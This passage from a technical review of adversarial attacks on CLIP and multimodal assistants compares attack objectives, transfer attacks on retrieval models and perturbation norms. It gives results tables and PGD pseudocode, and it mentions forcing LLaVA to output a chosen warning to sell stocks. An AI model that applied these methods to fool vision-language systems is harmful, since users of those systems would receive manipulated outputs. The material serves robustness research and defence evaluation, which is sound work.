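Zhao and colleagues suspect that the text target overfits to the encoder used for the attack. The modality gap makes this plausible. No natural image has a similarity of 0.57 to its caption, so the attacked embedding lies outside the region that ordinary images occupy, and there is no reason to expect another model to treat such an image in the same way. An image target lies within that region. The advantage of image targets varies widely between models, though, and neither attack achieved much by itself on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. Adding a stage that estimated gradients from the models' outputs for slightly altered images raised LLaVA's figure to 0.542.

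Later transfer attacks do far more damage to such assistants. Wang and colleagues ran two from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, on LLaVA with a budget of 16/255. Captions of the attacked images scored 21.1 and 19.1, on a scale where captions of clean images score 100. BaP, their own defence, raised these scores only to 24.6 and 23.6. Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack, which combines several surrogate encoders, on the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The model still captioned 18.0% of the images correctly, and the CSR defence raised this to 57.0%.

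An attacker with white-box access can make the assistant output a chosen text word for word. Schlarmann and colleagues did this by computing the loss on LLaVA's output text instead of the embedding, with target sentences such as a warning to sell one's stocks. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. No attempts succeeded at either 2/255 or 4/255 when LLaVA used an encoder that FARE had fine-tuned at 4/255.

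### The same model under three objectives

Nie and colleagues compared the different kinds of attack on ImageNet, using a CLIP vision transformer (ViT-B/16), an l_inf budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two other defences: ET3, which makes a small correction to every input, and their own BaP, which corrects only images that trigger a response it has built into one layer of the encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Away from text" is the cosine objective, "towards a class" raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, and "away from itself" is the label-free attack.

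| Attack | No defence | TTC | ET3 | BaP | CSR | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.9 | 40.9 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Away from text, PGD | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 34.6 | 60.3 | 46.2 |
| Away from text, APGD | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 60.1 | 45.9 |
| Towards a class, PGD | 0.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Towards a class, APGD | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 36.9 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| Away from itself, PGD | 0.1 | 10.2 | 15.9 | 42.4 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
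| Away from itself, APGD | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 46.0 |

The figures for the targeted attacks, too, are the share of images that keep their correct label, not how often the attack reached its chosen class.

Without a defence, every objective reduces accuracy to 0%, so the test can't rank them. At a budget of only 1/255, the embedding from ImageBind's encoder, which builds on CLIP's, rotated by about 30 degrees. With a shift that large, even an inefficient attack with no text in its loss moves the embedding far enough to change the predicted class. A much smaller budget might reveal differences between the objectives on undefended CLIP too.

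Against a defence, the direction in which the attack moves the embedding matters, because the defence limits how far the embedding can move or undoes part of the movement. With TTC, which pushes the embedding away from wherever the attack has left it, accuracy under PGD ranges from 2.7% to 25.4% depending on the attack's objective. The highest figure comes from targeted PGD, and replacing PGD with APGD cuts it to 6.2%. APGD with the cosine objective cuts accuracy to 0.3%, so an evaluation that used only targeted PGD would overstate TTC's robustness.

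The cosine objective is the strongest of the three against TTC but the weakest against CSR, where it lowers accuracy by barely two points. This may be partly because a perturbation pointing directly away from the correct text also reveals where that text lies, so a correction that pushes back tends to recover the right label. TTC also pushes back but shows the opposite pattern, so CSR's extra pull towards the blurred image may explain the difference.

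FARE's figures also hardly vary between attacks, but for a different reason than those of undefended CLIP. Its accuracy drops by about two points under every attack, whereas in Schlarmann and colleagues' white-box tests, the same budget cut a larger FARE encoder's accuracy from 70.4% to 33.3%. Nie and colleagues may have computed the perturbations on ordinary CLIP and then applied them to FARE, in which case FARE's results would measure how well the attacks transfer.

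The second test is not an independent check of the first. The two papers share four authors and report the same figures, to the decimal, for undefended CLIP and for TTC. Wang and colleagues report the highest accuracy for BaP under every attack they ran, but they did not include CSR, which has higher reported accuracy against all of these attacks.

No objective is the strongest against every defence, so the best available upper limit on each defence's robust accuracy is the lowest figure in its column: 0.3% for TTC, 0.9% for ET3, 34.6% for BaP and 45.0% for CSR.

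## Which text the image is moved away from: one prompt, many descriptions or a caption

The cosine objective moves an image away from its correct text, but an image usually has many correct texts. "A photo of a dog", "a furry animal that barks" and "a brown dog asleep on a sofa" may all describe the same photograph, and CLIP gives each a different embedding. The attacker has to pick one or combine several, and the perturbation may work less well against a model that uses other texts.

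### One template or an average of many

With a single template, the attacker encodes "a photo of a dog" and uses that embedding as t in the loss. Many CLIP classifiers put each class name into dozens of templates, such as "a sketch of a {label}" or "a low resolution photo of the {label}". Radford and colleagues used 80 for ImageNet. The classifier scales a class's embeddings to length one, averages them and scales the average to length one again. This still gives one vector per class, so the attack formulas stay the same.

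The second scaling matters for some losses. If the M embeddings of a class have an average pairwise cosine similarity of ρ, their average m has length

‖m‖ = √( 1/M + (1 − 1/M) ρ )

For five texts, this length is 0.92 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.87 if ρ is 0.7. Suppose an image has an average similarity of 0.26 to five "dog" texts with ρ = 0.8, and 0.25 to five "cat" texts with ρ = 0.7. Dividing by the two lengths gives 0.284 for "dog" and 0.287 for "cat", so the classifier predicts "cat". An attack with cross-entropy or the margin loss should therefore scale the averages exactly as the classifier does. The cosine objective involves only one class, so the second scaling multiplies its loss by a positive constant and does not change any sign step.

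### Does the attack carry over to other texts?

Suppose the attacker lowers the similarity s to a text t, but the classifier uses another text t′, whose cosine similarity to t is ρ. Splitting t′ into a part along t and a part along a perpendicular unit vector w gives the change in the image's similarity to t′:

Δs′ = ρ Δs + √(1 − ρ²) (w · Δu)

where Δu is the change in the scaled image embedding. The attack controls only the first term. If it lowers s by 0.05 and ρ is 0.9, the embedding would have to move by 0.103 along w to cancel the fall in s′. If ρ is 0.6, a movement of 0.038 is enough. An attack on one template should therefore carry over well to a similar template and less reliably to a long description.

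Zhang and colleagues tested this on the images from six animal classes. They had used PGD to lower each image's similarity to "A photo of a {label}", and they scored each image before and after the attack with three measures. The CLIP score is the similarity that the attack lowered. CuPL (customized prompts via language models) compares the image with a language model's descriptions of the class, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". WCA (weighted visual-text cross alignment) compares crops of the image with descriptions of the same kind.

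| Measure | Image side | Text side | Attacked images with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | whole image | one template | 100% |
| CuPL | whole image | written descriptions | 64.8% |
| WCA | several crops | written descriptions | 28.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images may fail to fool CLIP under the richer measures, and that CLIP becomes more confident about some of them. But the percentages count how often an attack lowers the image's score for the correct text, whether or not the label changes. If an attack on a picture of a dog raises the "dog" score from 0.30 to 0.31 and the "cat" score from 0.25 to 0.33, the experiment records a failed attack even though the label has changed from "dog" to "cat".

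WCA also crops the image and enlarges the crops to the encoder's input size. This cuts off part of the perturbation and stretches the rest, which the attack did not account for. CuPL and WCA use the same kind of text, so the crops probably explain more of the drop from 64.8% to 28.6% than the text does. A perturbation with no systematic effect would lower the score for about half of the images, so the perturbations here usually raised the WCA score. An attacker who expected WCA could include random crops in the loss and compute gradients through them.

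### Descriptions as the target

SAFT's averaged cosine loss moves the image away from the average embedding of several descriptions instead of the embedding of one template. Zhang and colleagues call this a semantic-ensemble attack.

SAFT-L gets its descriptions by prompting a language model with "What does a {label} look like?". In a variant, SAFT-M, GPT-4o-mini describes what the object in each class looks like and how it differs from others, based on five training images per class. Both kinds of model sometimes produce false details, so SAFT filters the answers. It encodes the bare class name and every description with CLIP's text encoder, ranks the descriptions by their cosine similarity to the name and keeps the top five. Because the filter measures only similarity to the class name, a false sentence that repeats the word "dog" could still rank highly.

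The filter accounts for part of SAFT-L's lead over TGA-ZSR at a budget of 1/255. SAFT-L's average robust accuracy under PGD is 35.35% with the filter and 33.64% without it, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR. The number of descriptions has a much less regular effect. The table gives average robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

| Descriptions per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
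|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 50.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 45.1 |

TGA-ZSR averages 47.1% on these four data sets, so SAFT-L does worse than its predecessor with three, four, seven, nine or ten descriptions. A single description gives half the gain that five give. If the benefit came from covering more of a class's meaning, accuracy should not drop by seven points between two descriptions and three. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because repeated runs in the main experiment differed by only a point or two on each of these data sets. Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions because of these results, and three of the four data sets count towards the 35.35% average, so that average somewhat favours SAFT-L.

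The gain also doesn't show that the attack itself improved. SAFT uses the descriptions both to compute the perturbations and as training targets for the attacked images, and either change could have helped. A cleaner test would train two encoders with the same target texts, computing the perturbations from a template for one and from descriptions for the other.

Zhang and colleagues argue that perturbations computed from one prompt overfit to its wording. They tested SAFT-L and TGA-ZSR with 13 templates, of which only "This is a photo of a {label}" was used to train TGA-ZSR. If TGA-ZSR had overfit to that wording, SAFT-L's lead should be larger on the other 12. The lead was 6.4 points on the training template and averaged 6.3 points on the others, ranging from 4.8 for "a toy {label}" to 7.0 for "a tattoo of the {label}". SAFT-L is better with every template, but TGA-ZSR seems to depend no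 more on its training template than SAFT-L does.

The advantage also depends on the training images. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet for one epoch instead of on Tiny-ImageNet for ten, SAFT-L reached 30.8% robust accuracy, slightly less than the 31.3% TeCoA reached with a single template. SAFT-L was still much more accurate on unaltered images, at 63.1% against 53.6%.

### Broader classes and captions

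The attacker can also choose a broader name for the class. An ImageNet picture of a horse is also a picture of an "equine", a class that includes zebras. Mistaking a horse for a zebra changes the narrow label but not the broad one, so an attack on the broad label has to move the image out of the whole equine class. Dong and colleagues found that images attacked at the broader level often fool the classifier at the narrow level too, and more often as the budget grows. They also found that TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE protect poorly against attacks on the broader classes, which their training never includes.

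Any fixed list of texts covers only some of the directions in which an embedding can move. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, show this for training methods that keep the class probabilities close to those of the original CLIP. To a close approximation, these methods penalise movement only along the differences between pairs of text embeddings, mostly pairs in which both texts are probable. Ten classes give at most nine independent directions in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Their method, TRAG, makes small changes to the word vectors of known texts, records the directions in which the text embeddings move, and penalises movement of the image embedding in those directions.

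Their comparison also suggests that using captions raises robust accuracy by about half a point over using no text. The encoders are ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. Average robust accuracy over 16 data sets was 26.3% for TeCoA, which uses one template per class; 29.3% for FARE, which uses no text; 29.9% for QT-AFT, which adds image captions to a constraint like FARE's; and 35.1% for TRAG. QT-AFT and FARE also differ in other details, so captions may not account for the whole difference between them.

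### Retrieval: several correct captions

In image search, the text is a caption and there is no list of classes. The usual test sets, Flickr30K and COCO, have about five captions per image. In image-to-text retrieval, the model ranks every caption in the collection by how well it matches the image. The result is correct at R@1 (recall at 1) if any of the image's own captions ranks first, and at R@10 if any of them is in the top ten. An attack therefore fails if even one of those captions stays within the cutoff.

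An attack can lower the average similarity of the correct captions and still leave one of them ranked first. Suppose the best wrong caption has a similarity of 0.27 to the image. One perturbation leaves the five correct captions at 0.28, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15. Their average is 0.206, but the attack fails because the caption at 0.28 still ranks first. Another perturbation leaves them at 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24. Their average is higher, at 0.248, but the attack succeeds because all five rank below the wrong caption. A loss that follows R@1 exactly would be the highest wrong similarity minus the highest correct one, which is the margin loss with captions in place of classes.

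Retrieval attacks often change the text as well as the image. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* introduced Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes because separate attacks can cancel out. If the image embedding turns 15 degrees away from a caption, and a changed word turns the caption's embedding 20 degrees in the same direction, the two end up five degrees closer than before. For CLIP, Co-Attack first replaces one word of the text with a plausible alternative. According to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024), it then perturbs the image to move its embedding away from those of both the changed text and the clean image. It measures these differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, applied here to embeddings.

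Co-Attack uses one caption per image. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether images perturbed this way on one model match their other captions on a second model. The first model was ALBEF. Like CLIP, ALBEF has an image encoder and a text encoder, but it adds a third network that reads both outputs together. For retrieval, it shortlists candidates by comparing embeddings, then re-ranks them with the third network. Co-Attack separated 80.6% of the images from all their captions in ALBEF. Of these images, 50.5% matched a caption the attack had ignored when tested on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training. On CLIP's vision transformer, 40.8% did.

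Their attack, SGA, uses all the captions and works in three stages:

1. It changes one word in each caption to make the caption less similar to the clean image.
2. It perturbs the image with PGD to move it away from all the changed captions at once. At each step it computes the loss on five copies of the image, resized to between 50% and 150% of the original.
3. It changes a word in the original caption again, this time to move it away from the perturbed image.

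The loss in the second stage is

L = −Σ_i Σ_r cos( f(R_r(x + δ)), g(t′_i) )

where R_r resizes the image by the factor r and t′_i is the i-th changed caption. The sum over captions works like SAFT's average, so SGA moves each copy of the image away from a single combined text. This text represents all the captions better than any one of them does, but the loss can still leave one caption in first place. With SGA, 28.9% of the images that had escaped every caption in ALBEF matched one of the other captions in TCL, down from 50.5%.

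The resized copies also help. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, ran SGA with and without them at a budget of 8/255. The copies raised its success rate from 70.1% to 87.9% on TCL and from 30.6% to 36.7% on CLIP's vision transformer. Adversarial images made on ALBEF have to be shrunk for CLIP, which takes smaller images, so a perturbation that survives resizing should have an advantage. This can't be the only reason the copies help, because the gain was larger on TCL, which needs no resizing.

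### From one retrieval model to another

The supplement to *Transform to Transfer* (CVPR 2026) compares several attacks on the 1,000 test images of Flickr30K. Each attack has an l_inf budget of 8/255, takes ten steps of 2/255 and may change one word per caption. The table gives the success rate of perturbations computed on ALBEF, which is the percentage of attacks that leave no correct caption ranked first. CLIP-ViT uses a vision transformer and CLIP-CNN uses a ResNet.

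| Attack | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93.74 | 24.30 | 10.67 | 14.05 |
| Co-Attack | 97.08 | 39.52 | 29.82 | 31.29 |
| SGA | 99.90 | 87.88 | 36.69 | 39.59 |
| DRA | 99.90 | 91.57 | 46.26 | 49.55 |
| Transform to Transfer | 100.0 | 99.89 | 92.27 | 93.36 |

Success on the source model is a poor predictor of transfer. PGD and SGA are only six points apart on ALBEF, but 64 points apart on TCL. On CLIP-ViT, SGA fails almost two times in three. The 2026 attack is the first in the table to fool CLIP reliably. On a stricter test, which requires removing every correct caption from CLIP-ViT's top ten, it succeeds in 78.7% of cases, compared with 14.1% for SGA.

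Gao and colleagues, who proposed DRA, suspected that SGA overfits its source model because it computes gradients only near the current adversarial image, which is itself built from that model's gradients. DRA also uses points inside the triangle whose corners are the clean image, the previous adversarial image and the current one. At each step, it computes a trial perturbation at several of these points and keeps the point whose perturbation moves the current image furthest from the text. It then resizes the image at that point, as SGA does, and uses the resulting gradients to update the adversarial image.

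*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings the wrong texts back into the loss. Its attack, RAO, lowers the image's similarity to its original and changed captions and raises its similarity to the changed captions of other images in the batch. It averages this loss over random crops, shifts, noise and resizing. RAO also stores the gradients from earlier steps and mixes them at random into ten candidate directions. It keeps the candidates that make the loss higher than on the clean image, computes a new gradient at each and adds up the resulting sign steps. Ten steps of RAO can therefore take many times as much computation as ten steps of PGD.

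At a budget of only 2/255, perturbations that RAO computes on ALBEF fool CLIP-ViT 62.3% of the time, compared with 33.4% for SGA. RAO's success rate is only 32.0% in the opposite direction, from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, but reaches 83.5% from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN. The perturbations computed on ALBEF also transfer to captioning, where they lower BLIP's score on COCO from 133.0 to 104.6.

### How much of the success comes from the changed word

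Most of these attacks alter the caption as well as the image, and the changed word accounts for much of their success on other models. Lu, Wang and colleagues tested attacks made on ALBEF against CLIP-ViT, with an image budget of 2/255. PGD on the image alone succeeded 9.0% of the time, while changing only one word of the caption succeeded 29.3% of the time. Of the attacks that change both, Co-Attack reached only 23.6% and SGA reached 33.4%. SGA's large lead over PGD therefore comes mostly from the changed word, and quadrupling the image budget adds only about three points to SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT.

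PGD's loss also puts it at a disadvantage. In the setup of Lu, Wang and colleagues, PGD uses no labels or captions. This may be why plain PGD succeeds on only 69.3% of images when *Transform to Transfer* runs it directly on CLIP-ViT at 8/255, while SGA succeeds on all of them.

Someone who uploads a picture to a search engine usually can't edit other people's captions or queries, so the image-only results are the relevant ones. When Shen and colleagues transferred RAO from CLIP-ViT to TCL, again at 2/255, the full attack succeeded in 33.8% of cases, the changed word alone in 20.1% and the perturbed image alone in 13.9%. Without the stored gradients and the random crops, shifts and resizing, the image attack succeeded in only 5.3%.

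## The choice of norm: many tiny changes or a few larger ones

The loss sets the direction in which an attack pushes the image embedding, and the norm limits how the attack can change the pixels. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which describes a test-time defence for CLIP, gives the limit as ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε without specifying p, but ε has no definite meaning until p is chosen. Under l_inf, a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. Under l_2, the same budget allows an average change of about a third of an 8-bit step per pixel value in an image of CLIP's usual size.

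### Three allowed sets

The three common norms restrict the perturbation as follows:

l_inf: max_i |δ_i| ≤ ε

l_2: √( Σ_i δ_i² ) ≤ ε

l_1: Σ_i |δ_i| ≤ ε

For an image with only two pixel values, the set of allowed perturbations is a square under the L∞ norm, a disc under the L2 norm and a square standing on one corner under the L1 norm. With more pixel values, these become a cube, a ball and a many-cornered diamond. Every pixel value has changed by the full ε at a corner of the cube, whereas only one has at a corner of the diamond and the others are unchanged. The ball has no corners, so it favours neither extreme.

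Under l_inf, changing one pixel value leaves just as much room for changing the next, so the attacker has no reason to leave any unchanged. Under l_1 and l_2, the pixels share one budget. Ten changes of 0.1 use as much of an l_1 budget as one change of 1, but their l_2 length is only 0.32, so spreading a change over many pixels uses less of an l_2 budget.

### The best small step under each norm

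A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about Σ g_i δ_i, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Under an l_inf limit of ε, the sign step gives the largest such increase, ε Σ |g_i|.

Under l_2, the sum equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points along the gradient and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖_2, with a rise of ε ‖g‖_2

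Under l_1, each unit of budget used on pixel value i raises the loss by |g_i|. The attacker should therefore use the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest derivative, which raises the loss by ε max_i |g_i|.

In all three cases the rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. If the perturbation has an l_p limit, the dual norm is l_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So l_inf is paired with l_1, l_1 with l_inf, and l_2 with itself.

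Take four pixel values with the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) and a budget of 0.1.

| Norm of the perturbation | Best perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 | 0.9 |
| l_2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5 | 0.5 |
| l_1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.4 |

The l_1 solution can't put a large budget into a single pixel value, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5, for example, can move by only 0.5 in either direction. The best linear solution therefore takes the values in order of the size of their derivatives, largest first, and pushes each to 0 or 1 until the budget is used up. With a budget of 10 and every value starting at 0.5, this changes 20 values. PGD would be very slow if it changed only one value per step, so practical l_1 attacks change a group of the values with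 the largest derivatives at once.

### PGD with an l_2 budget

In the PGD loop, an l_2 attack replaces the sign step and the projection:

```
G = gradient of L(s, y) with respect to z
d = z + alpha * G / length(G) - x     # step, then total perturbation
d = d * min(1, eps / length(d))       # back to the l_2 ball
z = clamp(x + d, 0, 1)                # back to valid pixel values
```

Here length(G) is the l_2 norm over all pixel values of one image. Taking it over a whole batch would give images with small gradients much shorter steps. As with the sign step, multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the step. Half precision is riskier here, though, because code that squares the derivatives in that format may compute a length of zero and divide by it. For example, the square of a derivative of 0.0001 is 0.00000001, which rounds to zero in half precision.

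The projection shrinks a perturbation that exceeds the l_2 limit and leaves any other unchanged. The perturbation can still push a bright pixel above 1, so the last line clips the pixel values to the valid range. Clipping only moves a pixel value closer to its original, so the result still meets the l_2 limit.

The order of shrinking and clipping affects how much of the budget the attack uses. Suppose the original values are 0.98 and 0.50, the proposed changes are 0.3 and 0.4, and ε is 0.25. The proposal has length 0.5, so shrinking halves the changes to 0.15 and 0.20. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.02, which reduces the length to 0.201 and leaves about a fifth of the budget unused. Clipping first gives 0.02 and 0.4, and shrinking then gives 0.012 and 0.250, which is also valid and uses the whole budget.

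Neither order gives exactly the nearest allowed point. To find that point, the attacker multiplies the proposal by a common factor and clips the result, searching for the largest factor up to 1 that keeps the clipped perturbation within ε. In the example, the factor is 0.623 and the changes are 0.02 and 0.249. An l_inf attack doesn't need this search.

### Converting a budget from one norm to another

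If all d = 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image change by 1/255, the perturbation has length

√150,528 / 255 = 387.98 / 255 = 1.52

The longest perturbation in the l_inf set with ε = 1/255 has an l_2 norm of about 1.52, so the set fits inside an l_2 ball of that radius. An image that resists every l_2 perturbation up to 1.52 therefore resists every l_inf perturbation up to 1/255.

Resistance at l_inf 1/255 doesn't guarantee resistance at l_2 1.52, because that l_2 budget also allows changing one pixel value from black to white. It guarantees resistance under l_2 only up to 1/255, or 0.0039.

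These containments compare the worst cases. To compare typical strength, one can ask which l_2 budget gives the same first-order rise in the loss. The two rises are equal when

ε_2 = ε_inf · ‖g‖_1 / ‖g‖_2

The ratio ‖g‖_1/‖g‖_2 depends on how evenly the gradient is spread. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.798σ. Then ‖g‖_1 is about 0.798σd and ‖g‖_2 is about σ√d, so the ratio is about 0.798√d. With √d = 387.98, that is about 310, so an l_inf budget of 1/255 matches an l_2 budget of about 310/255, or 1.21.

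| l_inf budget | l_2 ball that contains the cube | l_2 budget of equal first-order strength (Gaussian gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| 2/255 | 3.04 | 2.43 |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 4.86 |
| 8/255 | 12.17 | 9.71 |

If only 1% of the pixel values had nonzero derivatives, all of equal size, the ratio would be 39 and the matching budget for 1/255 would be 0.15. The figure of 1.21 is a rule of thumb for gradients spread over most pixel values.

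With a Gaussian gradient, the best l_2 perturbation also consists of many tiny changes. At a budget of 1.21, the typical change is 0.8 of an 8-bit step, and the largest change across all 150,528 values is probably under four steps. An l_2 limit permits a few large changes, but a first-order attack makes them only if the gradient is concentrated in a few values.

The strength of an attack with a given ε depends heavily on the norm. For this Gaussian gradient, an l_inf attack raises the loss 310 times as much as an l_2 attack with the same ε, and about 26,000 times as much as an l_1 attack.

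### An l_2 budget needs an image size

Enlarging a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 patch repeats every change 49 times. The largest change stays the same, but the l_2 length grows by a factor of 7 and the l_1 size by a factor of 49. A perturbation with an l_2 length of 0.5 on the small image has an l_2 length of 3.5 on the large one.

An l_2 budget of 0.5 is usual for CIFAR-10. By the Gaussian rule, it corresponds to about 2.9/255 under l_inf for an image with 3,072 values, but only 0.41/255 for one with 150,528 values. If an evaluator enlarges the images from the smaller size to the larger before the attack and keeps the budget at 0.5, the attack is seven times weaker by this measure.

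Resolution matters under l_inf too, since a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, measured this on a vision transformer that was not part of CLIP. The task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar data set with other classes. The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random pair of images, one from each set, in the right order. Changing each value by up to 1/255 reduced the AUROC from 97.98% to 41.33% when the attack was applied to the enlarged 384 by 384 image, but only to 93.11% when it was applied to the original small image.

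With the same l_2 budget ε, the larger image doesn't always make the attack easier. Enlarging a perturbation of the small image to 224 by 224 multiplies its l_2 norm by seven, so the perturbation may no longer fit the budget.

### CLIP under more than one norm

Fort attacked CLIP on the same task. The CLIP detector compares an image with two lists of words, one for each data set, and subtracts the best match on the CIFAR-10 list from the best match on the CIFAR-100 list. Fort used repeated sign steps to raise this difference for 128 CIFAR-10 images, so that they looked to the detector like members of CIFAR-100. At an l_inf size of 1/255, AUROC fell from 94.68% to below 10%. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector ranked most pairs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images the wrong way round. The CLIP detector was the least robust of those tested.

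Fort plots the results of a single attack against both norms, using the l_inf size and l_2 length of the same perturbation as it grew for each image. An attack with l_2 steps would probably have done more damage at the same l_2 length. To first order, a sign perturbation raises the loss by only ‖g‖_1 / (√d ‖g‖_2) times as much as the best perturbation of the same l_2 length, where g is the gradient and d is the number of input dimensions. This ratio is about 80% for a Gaussian gradient. The l_2 curves therefore probably overstate the detectors' robustness somewhat.

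Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured pixel perturbations only under l_inf, but their results also put an upper limit on the l_2 size. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fools each model. With DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, the median size was 0.0008 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and 0.0009 for ViT-B/16. In a 224 by 224 image, a perturbation with an l_inf norm of 0.0009 has an l_2 norm of at most 0.35. An l_2 budget of 0.35 was therefore enough to fool either model on half of the images, although CLIP may have mislabelled some of these before the attack.

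A direct l_2 test comes from Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*. They ran both APGD attacks from AutoAttack, with 100 iterations each, on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table compares CLIP with two ordinary classifiers that share a training recipe but trained against different norms, and with the image generator Stable Diffusion used as a classifier. (The paper's figures for its own defence are no evidence of robustness, because its appendix traces them to blocked gradients.)

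| Model | No attack | l_inf, 8/255 | l_2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 87.8 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Classifier trained against l_inf | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Classifier trained against l_2 | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 |

The choice of norm makes no difference for undefended CLIP at these budgets, but it reverses the ranking of the two trained classifiers. The one trained against l_2 leads by 15 points under l_2 and trails by almost 18 under l_inf.

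Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran the corresponding test on CLIP encoders fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA, both to resist l_inf perturbations of 4/255. The task was to predict which of two images people judge more similar to a reference image. The encoder picks the one with the higher cosine similarity to the reference, and the attacker perturbs the reference. Each attack ran 100 iterations of APGD on the cross-entropy over the two possible answers, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The NIGHTS dataset consists of synthetic images that differ in pose, colour or number of objects, and the BAPPS dataset consists of small photographic patches with various distortions. The figures are accuracy in percent.

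| Encoder | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, l_inf 4/255 | NIGHTS, l_2 3 | BAPPS, l_inf 4/255 | BAPPS, l_2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE ViT-B/32 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 89.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 | 21.5 | 12.1 |

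Across the four architectures tested, the l_2 attack did more damage than the l_inf attack to seven of the eight fine-tuned CLIP encoders on NIGHTS and to all eight on BAPPS. Under the Gaussian rule, the l_2 attack should have been milder, because an l_2 budget of 3 corresponds to an l_inf budget of only about 2.5/255.

Training against l_inf attacks may explain this. To first order, such training penalises ε‖g‖_1, the rise in loss that an l_inf attack can achieve. An encoder can lower ‖g‖_1 by concentrating its gradient in fewer pixels, which lowers ‖g‖_2 by less. If the gradient were spread equally over about a quarter of the pixel values and were zero elsewhere, the two attacks would be equally strong. Croce and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this is only a plausible explanation. It fits the l_inf-trained CIFAR-10 classifier above, which scored no better under an l_2 attack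 at 0.5 than under an l_inf attack that was nearly three times as strong to first order.

The l_2 results don't seem to come from a faulty attack. On a FARE encoder with a ConvNeXt architecture, increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 iterations lowered accuracy on NIGHTS from 66.1% to 65.6% under l_2 and left it at 74.3% under l_inf. The gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial images under either norm.

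LipSim, a similarity measure built to resist l_2 perturbations, shows the opposite pattern. Its most robust version scored 53.1% under l_2 and 32.8% under l_inf. An evaluation that uses only the norm from training will tend to overstate the model's robustness.

Tests of CLIP with an l_1 budget appear to be missing from the literature. The closest work is *XSPA* (2026), an attack that may change only the pixels on two diagonal lines across the image. In a 224 by 224 image, diagonals one pixel wide contain 448 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.9%. The attack disrupts classification on four CLIP-style encoders, so an attacker doesn't need access to the whole image. But *XSPA* fixes in advance which pixels may change, whereas an l_1 attacker would choose the most effective ones.

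### Why most papers use l_inf

Habit explains much of the use of l_inf. Wang, Jia and colleagues took their attack settings from a 2020 benchmark of image classifiers to make their results easier to reproduce. TeCoA and FARE trained against l_inf, so anyone who wants to compare a new defence with theirs has to test at the same budgets. Work on assistants still follows the convention, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results at l_inf 4/255 and 8/255. Comparability is a good reason to include l_inf, but it doesn't justify leaving out l_2.

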